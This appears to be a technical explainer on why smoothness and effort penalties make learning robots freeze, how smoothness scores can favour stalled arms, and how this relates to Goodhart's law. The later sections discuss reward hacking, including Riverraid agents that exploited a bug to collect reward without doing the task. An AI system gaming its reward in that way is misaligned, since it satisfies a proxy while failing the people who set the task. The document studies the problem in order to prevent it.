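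Seyde and colleagues also observed the loss of exploration directly by letting each policy move a point around a plane without task reward. The bang-bang policy covered the largest area, and the difference grew when they added an action cost, because the other policies then moved less.

Despite these results, bang-bang control isn't a good remedy for robots, because switching between extremes causes the kind of shaking that smoothness limits are meant to prevent. It also protects against inactivity only when the penalty is on the size of the action. An action-rate penalty is zero for a bang-bang policy that always outputs 1, but large for one that keeps switching.

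The penalties did less harm when rewards were dense. Seyde and colleagues added a squared-action penalty and an action-rate penalty, separately and together, to the dense-reward walker and quadruped tasks. The actions became smaller and smoother. The quadruped's performance on the original reward declined, but the researchers report no collapse to zero. This fits the effect of a narrow speed formula in the invented example.

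### Why the first useful movement looks worthless

The optimal control theory that Seyde and colleagues use shows how the form of an effort penalty affects inactivity. Let b be the future reward gained per unit of action at a given moment, and w the penalty weight. If the penalty is w|a|, the best action maximises

b·a − w|a|

If an action a brings a benefit of b·a and a penalty of w·|a|, the best action is zero whenever b is between −w and w, and otherwise the strongest action available. The robot therefore does not act on small benefits. If the penalty is w·a² instead, the best action is b/(2w), up to the limits of the motor. This penalty makes the action smaller, but it leaves the robot completely inactive only if b is zero.

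The trap can still occur with squared penalties, the usual choice for robots, because the algorithm estimates b from what the *current* policy does afterwards. If a standing robot lifts one leg and then goes back to standing, the lift achieves nothing, so its estimated benefit is about zero. The same lift would be valuable as the start of a gait, but the robot hasn't learned one yet. Similarly, backing up the opposite slope helps the mountain car only if it then accelerates towards the goal.

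### Halting to avoid a fall

A robot can also learn to stop because its attempts to move fail. In *DTC*, Jenelten, He and colleagues (2024) trained the ANYmal robot to cross stepping stones, gaps and narrow beams. A planner calculates where the body and feet should go, and the policy learns to follow the plan. 4,096 simulated robots trained one shared policy in parallel.

Jenelten and colleagues write that legged robots commonly hesitate in front of hard terrain during training. Most robots fail at the task, while a few earn higher average rewards "by refusing to act". Because the robots share a policy, the update makes all of them behave more like those few. Fewer robots then attempt the terrain, so the algorithm gets less of the experience it needs to improve.

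To counter this, the researchers added a *consistency reward*. The planner makes a new plan each time a foot is due to touch down, every 0.465 seconds, and the reward compares it with the previous one:

r = −Σ δt‖b_new − b_old‖ − wₚ‖p_new − p_old‖

Here b is the planned pose of the body at a given moment, p is the set of planned footholds, and wₚ is a weight. The sum runs over the period that both plans cover, in steps of δt = 0.01 seconds. If the robot follows its plan, it ends up roughly where the plan predicted, so the next plan differs little from the old one. If the plan moves the body forwards at 1 m/s but the robot stays where it is, it is about 46 cm behind after 0.465 seconds. The new plan has to start from there, and the robot loses reward for the difference between the plans. If the command is to stand still, the plans should agree and the robot should lose little reward.

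The consistency reward has a weight of 20, compared with 6 for hitting footholds and 0.02 for the action-rate penalty. With the finished policy, the real robot crossed four 0.6 m gaps and walked along a 1.8 m beam, succeeding in all four trials of each. But the results don't show how much the consistency reward contributed, because none of the simulation tests removed it. Those tests varied the planner's update rate, the policy's inputs and the errors in its terrain map.

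Jenelten and colleagues found another form of inactivity, unrelated to falling. When the planner made a new plan at every policy step (50 times a second), it kept adapting the plan to the robot's current position. A robot that lagged behind soon received an easier plan, so it could collect some reward through what they call "lazy" behaviour. Planning only at touch-down removed this opportunity and required about 23 times less computation for planning.

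According to Chen and colleagues, the humanoid that halted in front of stepping stones and beams was also avoiding falls. Besides offering the bonus for keeping roughly to the commanded speed, they gave the robot time to recover from failed attempts. When it tilted more than 63° from upright, the simulator ended the episode with a probability of only 1% per step, which left about two seconds on average. In a later stage, where one reward was available only beyond an obstacle, they started some of the robots on the far side. Those robots collected the reward immediately, so the training data linked the far side to the reward before any robot had crossed.

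The policy that learned from the simulator's full terrain data eventually crossed the stones and beams in 99.9% of simulated trials. By the rough calculation in the previous section, crossing scores better than halting once the chance of success exceeds 61%, even without the speed bonus. Halting was therefore probably a local optimum, scoring better than an attempted crossing while the robot usually fell but much worse once it had learned to cross. Chen and colleagues' ablation table has no run without the bonus, so other factors may also have helped the robot learn to cross.

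### Is the cause the cost of motion or the risk of falling?

Where a robot stops can help explain why it stops. If the penalty for motion is too high, the robot stands still even on flat ground, because it incurs the penalty wherever it walks. If the cause is the risk of falling, it walks up to the obstacle and stops there, as Chen and colleagues' humanoid did.

An engineer can test the possible causes one at a time. If setting the smoothness and effort penalties to zero gets the robot to cross, the penalties were at least part of the problem. Filling the gaps between the stepping stones, while still rewarding the robot for stepping on the stones, removes most of the risk but keeps the movements similar. If the robot crosses only in this version, falls are the likelier cause. Each test needs a fresh training run because a policy that has already lost its exploration noise may stay still under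 any reward.

The two causes can also act together. Crossing a gap takes larger and faster movements than ordinary walking, so it brings a larger penalty and a higher risk of falling. But the two causes need different remedies, because lowering the weight on action rate doesn't reduce the reward a robot loses by falling.

### How to tell a local optimum from the true one

When a reward has a single penalty, an engineer can tell whether inactivity is the true optimum by comparing the penalty's weight with a working gait's break-even weight. If there are several penalties, the engineer can take any policy that performs the task and calculate its return under the full reward, with the penalties at their intended weights. If that return is higher than the inactive policy's, inactivity is not the true optimum. The active policy can come from any source, such as an earlier run, a different algorithm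 or a hand-written controller.

In Liang and colleagues' experiments, the Unitree Go1 stopped moving at high commanded speeds when the energy bonus had a weight of 1.5, but a policy trained with a weight of 1 ran at those speeds. Scoring the running policy under the larger weight would show whether the reward favoured stopping or training never found a fast gait.

For a fair comparison, both policies should run without exploration noise, since the noise adds 2nσ² to the action rate, and receive the same commands from the same starting positions. It also helps to compare the scores separately for each commanded speed, because the break-even weight varies with speed and an average would hide this.

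If no working policy exists, the engineer can lower the penalty weight until the robot learns to walk, then raise it in small steps and continue training after each. A gait learned under a weak penalty is often jerkier than necessary, and further training can reduce its action rate, which raises its break-even weight.

A robot may still be walking when the weight reaches its intended value even if standing still would score higher. A gait can be a local optimum too, since a robot that moves its legs slightly less may trip. In the invented example, standing still outscores the skilled gait at a weight of 0.5, but a robot that was already walking when the weight reached 0.5 might keep walking. The engineer still has to compare the two scores to find out which behavior the reward favors.

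Hwangbo and colleagues effectively carried out the first part of this procedure. Their penalties rose during training to at least about 90% of full strength, and ANYmal was still walking at the end. This supports their view that standing still was only a local optimum, although comparing the costs of the walking and standing policies would give stronger evidence.

If the robot stops walking as the weight on the smoothness penalty rises, standing still may have become the best policy, or the gait may have broken down before training could smooth it. A smoother gait might also exist that no run has found. One active policy that outscores standing still is enough to show that inactivity isn't the best policy, but failed runs can't prove that it is. To prove that, the engineer needs a lower limit on the action rate of any gait that does the task, derived for instance from how far and how fast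 the legs must swing. If the penalty at that limit exceeds the task reward gained by walking, no gait can outscore standing still, and the reward has to change.

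## What happens when smoothness is used to choose policies or training data?

An engineer may use smoothness scores to choose among trained policies, or among recorded demonstrations that a new policy will learn from. The robot never receives the score during training, so it can't learn to stand still from it, but the score can favour a robot that stalls for some other reason.

The evidence comes from robot arms that handle objects. Most of their policies were trained by *imitation*, learning to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations, with no smoothness penalty. The results therefore show which behaviour the smoothness measures favour, but not how often a penalty in reinforcement learning produces inactivity.

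### Arms that fail by barely moving

Mai, Zhu and Do (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, compared seven policies that control simulated arms from camera images and a written instruction. They also counted *low-motion failures*:

rate = (100/N) Σₑ 1[episode e failed] · 1[mₑ < τ]

mₑ = (1/(T − 1)) Σₜ ‖aₜ − aₜ₋₁‖

N is the number of episodes, T is the number of steps in an episode, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The quantity mₑ is the average change in the action, like the action rate but without the square. An episode counts if it failed and its average change was below the threshold τ.

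On a benchmark called LIBERO, six of the seven policies succeeded in more than 95% of episodes, and low-motion failures made up at most 1.3%. Stalled robots could therefore hardly affect the average smoothness. RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots, was harder. Mai and colleagues ran three of the policies on it:

| Policy | Success rate | Action change in successes | Action change in failures | Low-motion share of successes | Low-motion share of failures |
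|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 44.3% | 0.0576 | 0.0336 | 25.1% | 95.3% |
| FastWAM | 67.3% | 0.0600 | 0.0312 | 25.0% | 99.8% |
| LingBot-VA | 81.6% | 0.0295 | 0.0346 | 25.0% | 32.9% |

Nearly all the failures of π0.5 and FastWAM were low-motion. Their commands changed a little over half as much per step when they failed as when they succeeded, while LingBot-VA's changed slightly more when it failed than when it succeeded.

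The stalled episodes made π0.5, the least successful policy, look smooth. The size of its second difference averaged about 0.015 over all episodes, compared with about 0.020 for LingBot-VA, which succeeded about twice as often.

About 25% of each policy's *successful* episodes were also low-motion. Mai and colleagues don't state the threshold, but they may have set a separate one for each policy, at the level that a quarter of its successes fall below. A single threshold would be unlikely to give three such similar shares, because LingBot-VA's commands changed only half as much as the others' in successful episodes. If thresholds were set separately in this way, a low-motion failure had less action change than about three quarters of the same policy's successes, but the robot could still have been moving. About 25% of failures would then be low-motion even if failures and successes had the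 same spread of action change. LingBot-VA's 32.9% is not far above that, but the shares for π0.5 and FastWAM are.

Many of the stalled arms had probably started the task. According to the paper's rough measurements of object movement, π0.5 grasped an object in 74.5% of episodes. It succeeded in 44.3%, so if the measurements are right, at least 30% of episodes included a grasp but still failed, which is more than half of all failures.

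The meaning of low motion also depends on what the commands control. RoboTwin's actions are target joint angles, so constant commands hold the arms in one pose. But LIBERO's actions are changes in the robot hand's position, so a constant command can move the arm steadily. On LIBERO, the formula could count an arm that moves steadily past its target as a low-motion failure.

### Choosing demonstrations by smoothness

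A policy that learns by imitation also copies the faults in its demonstrations, so engineers often try to remove the bad ones first. Smoothness scores are attractive for this because they are cheap to calculate and need no training. Bassi (2026), in *Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success*, tested four scores, all of which are lower for supposedly better demonstrations:

- *Spectral arc length* splits the speed of the robot's hand into frequencies and measures how long and jagged the resulting curve is.
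- *Envelope distance* divides the hand's path wherever the gripper opens or closes, fits a smooth curve to each piece, and averages the distance between the path and the curve.
- *Jerk* is the average size of the third difference of the hand's position.
- *Path length* is the total distance the hand travels.

RINSE, another 2026 method for selecting demonstrations, introduced the first two measures for this purpose as improvements on cruder ones such as jerk. Its designers assumed that someone had already removed the failed demonstrations, but Bassi tested what happens when they remain.

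He used robomimic, a public collection of robot demonstrations. One of its sets contains 3,900 machine-generated attempts to pick up a can and put it in place, of which 716, or 18.4%, succeeded. Every attempt lasts exactly 150 steps, which matters because some smoothness scores mainly measure duration. In another robomimic set, recorded by human operators, spectral arc length separated better operators from worse ones almost perfectly, but so did recording length alone. Among recordings of similar length, spectral arc length lost most of its advantage.

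Bassi used *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well each score separated successes from failures. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a better score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is no better than chance, and below 0.5 means failures tend to get the better scores.

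Envelope distance had an AUROC of 0.376, so the failed attempt looked cleaner than the successful one in about 62% of pairs. Path length also had an AUROC below 0.5, as one would expect if the arm travels less in failed attempts. Jerk had an AUROC of 0.706.

Bassi then trained a new policy by imitation on the best-scoring half of the demonstrations, using ten random seeds for each of the four scores. He also trained a different kind of network, a *diffusion policy*, which produces actions by gradually removing noise from a random signal. He did this for only two of the scores, with five seeds each.

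| Demonstrations used | AUROC of the score | Success rate, first network | Success rate, diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best half by jerk | 0.706 | 33.2% | 21.2% |
| Best half by spectral arc length | 0.454 | 33.2% | – |
| Best half by path length | 0.421 | 31.0% | – |
| Best half by envelope distance | 0.376 | 24.0% | 9.2% |
| Random half | – | 36.0% | 11.6% |
| Unselected set of the same size | – | 38.0% | 12.0% |
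| The 716 successes only | – | 89.2% | 54.4% |

With the first network, selecting by envelope distance did 12 percentage points worse than selecting a random half (95% confidence interval 7.6 to 16.6). The difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Selecting by spectral arc length or jerk made no detectable difference.

With the diffusion policy, envelope distance again came last, but its deficit of 2.4 points was too small to distinguish from chance with five seeds. Selecting data by jerk now raised success by 9.6 points over a random half. Bassi suggests that the action encoding may have handicapped the diffusion policy and contributed to this reversal. Either way, whether selecting by jerk helped depended on which network was trained.

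Training on the 716 successes produced by far the best policies, even though that set was less than half the size of the others. An engineer who has success labels should therefore use them before considering smoothness.

The results on success come from one task with machine-generated failures, and human operators may fail in other ways. Bassi also rebuilt envelope distance from its published description, so his version may differ from the original code.

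### Why a hovering arm looks clean

Bassi examined one successful and one failed demonstration. In the successful one, the hand descends, grasps the can and moves sideways between steps 12 and 96. A smooth curve fits this motion poorly, with an average distance of 0.259 between the motion and the curve. The failed demonstration contains one comparable movement, the initial approach, which ends at step 24 and has an average distance of 0.213. The hand then hovers at one height while the gripper repeatedly opens and closes, and the average distance stays below 0.014 in every later piece of the motion.

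Averaging over all 150 steps turns this into a large difference in favour of the failure:

- Success: 84/150 × 0.259 ≈ 0.145 from the main movement alone.
- Failure: 24/150 × 0.213 ≈ 0.034 from the approach, plus less than 0.012 from the hovering.

Bassi calculated scores of 0.144 and 0.042 with the full method. The arm that did the task scored worse because it spent more of its time making the movements the task requires.

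Jerk was higher in the failed attempt (124.1) than in the successful one (71.6) because the hovering hand made small but abrupt movements. Across the whole set, jerk also averaged higher in failures (112.8) than in successes (85.7). Two demonstrations can only illustrate the mechanism, but the mechanism is consistent with the AUROC values of both measures.

Jerk is not a safe alternative, though. It detected these failures because the hovering arms jittered, but an arm that froze completely would have had zero jerk and ranked above every success. Mai and colleagues measured the third difference of the commands rather than of the hand's position. It was higher in failures than in successes for FastWAM (0.0375 against 0.0339), although nearly all those failures were low-motion, but lower in failures for π0.5 (0.0211 against 0.0237).

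### When smoother attempts do succeed more often

Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prism-GRPO*, found a strong association in the opposite direction, with successful attempts tending to be smoother. Their policies learned first from demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning. For each of four RoboTwin tasks, they ran the most successful policy on 256 randomised scenes, with 56 attempts per scene. Among scenes with both successes and failures, the successes were smoother on average in 87% to 100% of scenes, depending on the task and the smoothness measure.

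Comparing attempts within the same scene controls for how difficult the scene is. A policy may move more smoothly and succeed more often in easy scenes, which would produce a correlation between smoothness and success even if the two were unrelated within any one scene.

The researchers used three smoothness measures. One counts how often the least steady arm joint reverses direction, another averages the reversals over all arm joints, and the third is the average size of the third difference of the commands. They convert each raw measurement r into a score between 0 and 1:

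q = max(0, 1 − max(0, r − r₀)/T)

Here T is a scale the researchers choose for the measure, and r₀ is an allowance for movements the task requires. The allowance is zero except for the least-steady-joint measure on two tasks, picking up a can and striking a block with a hammer. Successful attempts at those tasks normally include several reversals, so they set r₀ to 12, the median count among successful attempts before reinforcement learning.

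Suppose T is also 12, the value used for another task, and a successful attempt has a count of 10. The attempt scores 1 − 10/12 = 0.17 without the allowance and 1 with it. A frozen arm scores 1 in both cases. The allowance therefore stops the measure from penalising necessary movement, but a successful attempt can at best tie with a frozen arm.

The positive association must therefore come from how these policies failed. Deng and colleagues list one-sided grasps, slipping grippers, dropped blocks and missed hammer strikes among the common failures. An arm that makes these mistakes is still moving, and it may make extra abrupt movements as it tries to recover.

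### Using smoothness to separate equal outcomes

Deng and colleagues also used smoothness during reinforcement learning. Their algorithm compares a group of attempts at the same scene, so it learns nothing when all the attempts get the same reward. They added a small quality score to the success reward:

R = success + λq

Each attempt's score is its success, which is 0 or 1, plus a smoothness term weighted by λ = 0.2. A successful attempt scores at least 1 and a failed attempt at most 0.2, so even the smoothest failure scores below any success. On the task of lifting a pot with both arms, matching the ordinary method's success rate took 25% to 44% fewer attempts with the three smoothness measures.

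This ordering applies to individual attempts, and inactivity can still have a higher *expected* reward. A policy that attempts the task with success probability p and average smoothness q earns p + λq on average, while a frozen arm earns λ. Attempting the task is better only if

p > λ(1 − q)

With λ = 0.2 and very rough movement (q = 0), the policy needs a success rate above 20%. If q is 0.5, the threshold falls to 10%. The risk is therefore greatest early in training, when most attempts fail. If every attempt in a group fails, the algorithm favours the smoothest failure, which may be the one that moved least. The researchers reduced this risk by starting from policies that already had some skill. In their smoothness experiments, success improved and the arms did not freeze.

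### How the findings fit together

Mai and colleagues and Deng and colleagues both obtained their main findings on the RoboTwin benchmark, so the benchmark can't explain why the findings differ. But they tested different policies, and only Deng and colleagues compared attempts within a scene. How the arms failed probably matters too. The table below shows how a failed attempt would typically compare with a successful one under three measures, assuming the commands are target positions.

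| How the arm fails | Action change | Envelope distance | Jerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezes | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Hovers and jitters | Usually lower | Lower | Often higher |
| Keeps moving but slips, misses or drops the object | Similar or higher | Similar or higher | Similar or higher |

A smoothness score can identify successful attempts if most failures are of the kind in the last row, but it rates failures above successes if most of them involve a frozen arm. Adding enough policies that freeze the arm to a set can reverse the correlation between smoothness and success.

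An engineer without success labels can check whether a smoothness score separates successes from failures by labelling a random sample of attempts by hand and calculating the score's AUROC on it. A value clearly above 0.5 shows that it does for that dataset and policy, but the engineer has to repeat the check when either changes. Even if the score separates them, Bassi's experiments with jerk show that training on the selected data may not help.

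### Comparing smoothness among successes only

Yu, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Action Residuals*, avoided rewarding stalled arms by measuring smoothness only on successful runs. They started with an imitation policy for a simulated assembly task and compared several ways of improving it by reinforcement learning. Their own method adjusts a compact internal signal of the policy. The main alternative, Policy Decorator, adds a correction directly to the policy's actions. They also combined this alternative with the smoothing loss of Mysore and colleagues at two strengths. They tested every policy on the same 150 starting layouts:

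| Policy | Success rate, all layouts | Mean jerk, successful runs (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|
| Original imitation policy | 37.3% | 10.0 |
| Policy Decorator | 90.7% | 32.3 |
| Policy Decorator with weak smoothing | 96.0% | 29.7 |
| Policy Decorator with strong smoothing | 73.3% | 19.2 |
| Yu and colleagues' method | 98.7% | 19.7 |

The original policy had the lowest jerk by a wide margin, although it failed in almost two thirds of the layouts. An engineer who chose by jerk alone would pick this policy, the worst in the table, even with jerk measured only in successful runs. That restriction stops a frozen arm's failures from improving its score, but it doesn't account for how often a policy fails.

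If policies first had to reach a success rate of at least 90%, only Policy Decorator, its weakly smoothed version and Yu and colleagues' method would remain. Yu and colleagues' method has the lowest jerk of the three. Its jerk is almost the same as the strongly smoothed policy's, but its success rate across layouts is 25 percentage points higher.

Even a comparison among successes can be unfair if the policies succeed on different layouts. The original policy's jerk was measured over 56 successful runs, and the jerk of Yu and colleagues' method was measured over 148. If the original policy solved mostly the easy layouts, part of the difference in jerk may come from the layouts. Comparing only the layouts that both policies solved would remove this problem, as long as enough remain.

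In the RoboTwin results, the average second difference among successful episodes was 0.0159 for π0.5 and 0.0173 for LingBot-VA. The gap is much smaller than over all episodes, but π0.5 still appears smoother, possibly because it solved an easier selection of tasks.

### How to screen without choosing an inactive policy

In the invented walking example, the robot should move at 0.5 m/s. Standing still has an action rate of 0, the skilled gait has 2, and the clumsy gait has 6. Screening by action rate alone selects standing still.

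Training more candidates raises the chance that a smoothness ranking will select an inactive policy. Suppose 5% of training runs end with an inactive policy. The chance that at least one of 20 runs does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A smoothness ranking puts that inactive policy first, even though the engineer has many working policies to choose from.

The safest procedure is to require success at the task before comparing smoothness. If the robot in the example must come within 0.1 m/s of the commanded speed, standing still and the clumsy gait both fail, and only the skilled gait is left. The requirement should apply to each commanded speed separately, so that a robot can't pass while standing still at the slow ones.

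Some engineers may want a single number that combines task performance and smoothness. Subtracting a weighted action rate from the task reward brings back the problem of the break-even weight. Multiplying the two is safer, but only if inactivity scores zero on the task. Suppose the smoothness score is 1/(1 + action rate):

| Policy | Smoothness score | Task reward × smoothness | Pass or fail × smoothness |
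|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Clumsy gait | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Skilled gait | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Standing still scores highest in the middle column because the exponential speed reward gives it 0.37 even without movement. It doesn't score highest in the last column because the task factor is 0 for any policy that doesn't reach the required speed and 1 otherwise.

The engineer can then compare smoothness among successful runs, using the same commands and starting positions for every policy. The comparison should also include each policy's success rate over *all* runs, because a policy that succeeds only in easy conditions may look smooth.

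**Reporting low-motion failures** also helps show whether a policy fails by stalling or by making mistakes while it moves. The report should state the threshold for low motion. A fixed amount of measured movement is easier to interpret than a threshold based on each policy's own successes, and it also works when a constant command moves the robot. The report should also give the share of successes below the threshold, because a large share means the threshold includes normal movement.

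Finally, the evaluation should **include an idle baseline**, a policy that sends one constant command for the whole episode. For a robot controlled by target positions, this command should hold the starting pose. Knox and colleagues similarly calculated the return of a parked car under published driving rewards. The baseline takes almost no effort to run, and it shows how good a smoothness score a robot can get without attempting the task. If it scores better than policies that do the task, it isn't safe to select policies by smoothness alone.

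If the idle baseline passes on commands that require movement, the success test is too lenient. In the example, a tolerance of 0.5 m/s would let standing still pass, and the smoothness comparison would then select it.

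## Is this a case of Goodhart's law?

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart argued that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". An engineer who penalises jerky motion to get a good gait, and gets a motionless robot, seems to have a textbook example. The label also implies that a stronger training algorithm would make the result worse. That is true at some penalty weights, but at others a stronger algorithm is needed to get the robot moving.

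### Smoothness is a good sign only in a robot that walks

Action rate is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that the designer uses in place of what they actually want. The table below extends the invented example to five policies, all commanded to walk at 0.5 m/s. Quality is the mark out of ten that an engineer would give each robot after watching it.

| Policy | Action rate | Quality | Reward at weight 0.1 | Reward at weight 0.5 |
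|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled gait | 2 | 9 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Heavy-footed gait | 3 | 8 | 0.70 | −0.50 |
| Shaky gait | 4 | 5 | 0.60 | −1.00 |
| Rocking on the spot | 0.5 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Standing still | 0 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

All three gaits reach the commanded speed, and the smoother ones are better. Among these gaits, the correlation between smoothness (the negative of the action rate) and quality is 0.96. Across all five policies, it is −0.71.

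A robot can have a low action rate because it coordinates its legs well or because it hardly moves them. A robot that walks at the commanded speed has to move its legs, so only good coordination can make it smooth. Smoothness is therefore a proxy for quality only when the robot does its task. The relationship was measurably reversed in Bassi's can-placing demonstrations, where failed attempts usually looked cleaner than successful ones.

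A proxy can be unsafe to optimise even when the correlation is positive, because optimisation selects the policy with the highest score. With twenty copies of each gait and a single robot that stands still, the correlation is 0.56, but the smoothest robot is the one that stands still.

The table also shows how an engineer can miss an excessive weight. The three gaits rank correctly under both weights, as they would under any positive weight. An engineer who tunes the penalty by comparing only working gaits therefore won't see that, at 0.5, both motionless policies score higher than all three.

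*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a similar problem in rewards learned from human preferences. It writes the reward as

r = αq + (1 − α)s

where q is true acceptability, s is a feature that earns reward without mattering in itself, and α is between 0 and 1. The damage depends on how s varies with q. In the walking example, s is smoothness, and it is highest where q is lowest.

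### Which variant of the law fits?

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) use the term "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimisation makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. They distinguish four variants: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

**Regressional** Goodhart comes from noise. If the proxy equals the goal plus a random error, the policy with the best score probably benefited from a favorable error. An engineer who picks the smoothest of many working gaits should expect it to be slightly worse than its score suggests, but the choice still helps. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only this weak effect when the errors follow a normal distribution. If very large errors are common enough, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. Noise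 doesn't explain inactivity, because a motionless robot's action rate is exactly zero and measuring it more carefully wouldn't change that.

**Extremal** Goodhart fits better. Here, selection for a high score leads to a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give a simple model of one form, a *change in regime*, with G for the goal and M for the proxy:

G = M + x when M ≤ a

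G = M + y when M > a

Let M be smoothness, and let a be the highest smoothness at which the robot can still do the task. Quality rises with smoothness up to a. Beyond a, the robot can no longer walk, so quality drops abruptly and y is far below x.

According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), typical outputs avoid extremal Goodhart, and the danger comes from optimising so hard that the result is no longer typical. Standing still is unusual because it has an extreme score but is also an ordinary behaviour. Many robots start their training with it, so even a weak optimiser can find it.

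Causal Goodhart requires someone to intervene in the system, whereas extremal Goodhart requires only selection among existing states. Screening finished policies for smoothness is therefore an extremal case, while training with a smoothness penalty also has a causal element. Among working gaits, good coordination produces both smoothness and quality, but training can instead lower the action rate directly by shrinking the robot's movements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a comparable example from language models. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are long, but selecting for length then yields longer answers that are no better. The result is worse for the robot, because shrinking its movements also stops it from walking.

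**Adversarial** Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant's examples include the story of a bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed cobras. A walking policy has no separate goal and no information about what the engineer measures. Even if we treated the training algorithm as the bounty hunter, the measure would still fail because of the change in regime.

### Why performance can rise before it falls

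*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains the effect geometrically. It describes a policy by its *occupancy measure* η, a list of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The return is a weighted sum, J = η·R, where R lists the reward for each state and action. The possible occupancy measures form a solid with flat faces, and training moves through it in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest.

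Inside the solid, this direction also raises the true return as long as the angle between the two rewards is less than 90°. Eventually the path hits a face and has to turn along it. The proxy return still rises after that, but the true return may fall.

The invented example can show this if the robot picks standing still, the earlier clumsy gait or the skilled gait at the start of each episode. The solid is then a triangle, with one policy at each corner. Suppose the engineer wants a penalty weight of 0.1 but sets 0.5 by mistake. The angle between the two rewards is about 45°, and training that starts with equal probabilities takes this path:

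| Stage | Standing still | Clumsy gait | Skilled gait | Return at weight 0.5 | Return at weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | −0.64 | 0.42 |
| Path reaches an edge | 54% | 0% | 46% | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| End | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.37 | 0.37 |

At first, training mainly eliminates the clumsy gait, which is an improvement under either weight. After that, training can raise the mistaken reward only by replacing the skilled gait with standing still.

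Karwowski and colleagues looked for such a rise and fall in small simulated environments such as grids, trees and randomly generated problems. They drew pairs of reward functions at random and blended them to get proxies at different distances from the true reward. In 19.3% of experiments, performance on the true reward rose and then fell. This figure isn't an estimate of how often robots become inactive, because the rewards were random and the training method was value iteration. Value iteration solves such small problems almost exactly, so it doesn't get stuck the way a walking robot's training can.

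### Would stopping early help?

The same researchers propose a rule for when to stop training. The engineer supplies an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when

(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved in η) < sin(θ)·‖R₁‖

where ‖R₁‖ is the length of the proxy reward vector, counting only directions in which η can change. Below this threshold, at least one reward within the angle θ would get worse if training went on.

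In the triangle, the threshold for θ = 45° is about 1.45. The gain per unit of distance is 2.05 on the way to the edge and 0.26 along it, so training stops at the edge. The return at the intended weight is then 0.57, which is better than standing still (0.37) but well below always using the skilled gait (0.80).

The rule prevented the drop in every experiment by Karwowski and colleagues, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. They recommend it mainly where avoiding the drop is essential. A reader commenting on their blog post, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, expected the rule to stop training too soon to be useful. For example, in a game where the character must run to the right, early progress also makes falling into a pit more likely, so a rule that guards against a reward for falling would stop training before the character learns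 its first jump. Another reader replied that a limit on the angle can exclude a reward so opposed to the goal.

Stopping early is unlikely to help a robot that becomes inactive near the start of training. The initial improvement depends on starting inside the solid, with a policy that tries everything. A robot whose first policy holds the standing pose starts close to the corner where training at a weight of 0.5 will end, so there is little or no improvement to preserve. At a weight of 0.1, the problem is that training hasn't found the skilled gait, which stopping sooner won't fix.

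Saving copies of the policy during training can help if the robot walks first and stops later, for instance because the engineer raises the penalty weight over time. The engineer can then keep the copy that does the task best. To do this, the engineer has to measure task performance directly but doesn't need to estimate θ.

### Can a penalty be light enough to be safe?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Suppose the designer cares only about the task reward and the robot has only the three policies of the original example. The task reward and the penalised reward are then hackable once the penalty weight exceeds 0.055, the clumsy gait's break-even weight.

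If the robot can also choose at random, even a weight of 0.02 is too high. A robot that chooses between standing still and the skilled gait with equal probability earns an average task reward of 0.685, slightly less than the clumsy gait's 0.70. After the penalty, the random choice scores 0.67 and the clumsy gait 0.58.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version for problems with finitely many states and actions. When all policies are allowed, including those that choose actions at random, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. A smoothness penalty that the designer doesn't value for its own sake will therefore almost always misrank some pair of policies. This is also true of penalties that work well, such as the one at 0.02, where the skilled gait still scores highest. Skalse and colleagues also say that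 a hackable reward is far from guaranteed to be hacked.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested how much harm nine flawed rewards do. Four were *misweighted*, meaning that they contained the right considerations in the wrong proportions. Only one of these four lowered true performance, compared with four of the other five. This is only weak evidence that smoothness penalties are safe, because all four gave some consideration too little weight, whereas inactivity comes from giving smoothness too much. One of the four under-penalised jerky movement in the game Riverraid. Pan and colleagues don't count it among the failures, but with longer training its true reward rose and then fell. An engineer who cuts the smoothness weight to avoid inactivity can therefore end up penalising jerky movement too little.

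Another of their Riverraid rewards favoured staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Some agents exploited a bug that kept the plane at the start of the level while the game clock kept running. This earned them a high reward because the plane survived and fired few shots.

### Proxies that depend on a base policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a *base policy*, such as an existing controller, and this definition suits the five-policy example well. A reward is a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the base policy.

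If the base policy picks one of the three gaits in the five-policy table at random, smoothness qualifies as a proxy, with a correlation of 0.96. But the smoothest available policy, standing still, has a quality of 0, while the base policy averages 7.3. The correlation does not reflect this because the base policy never stands still.

Laidlaw and colleagues' remedy is to penalise departures from the base policy. They maximise

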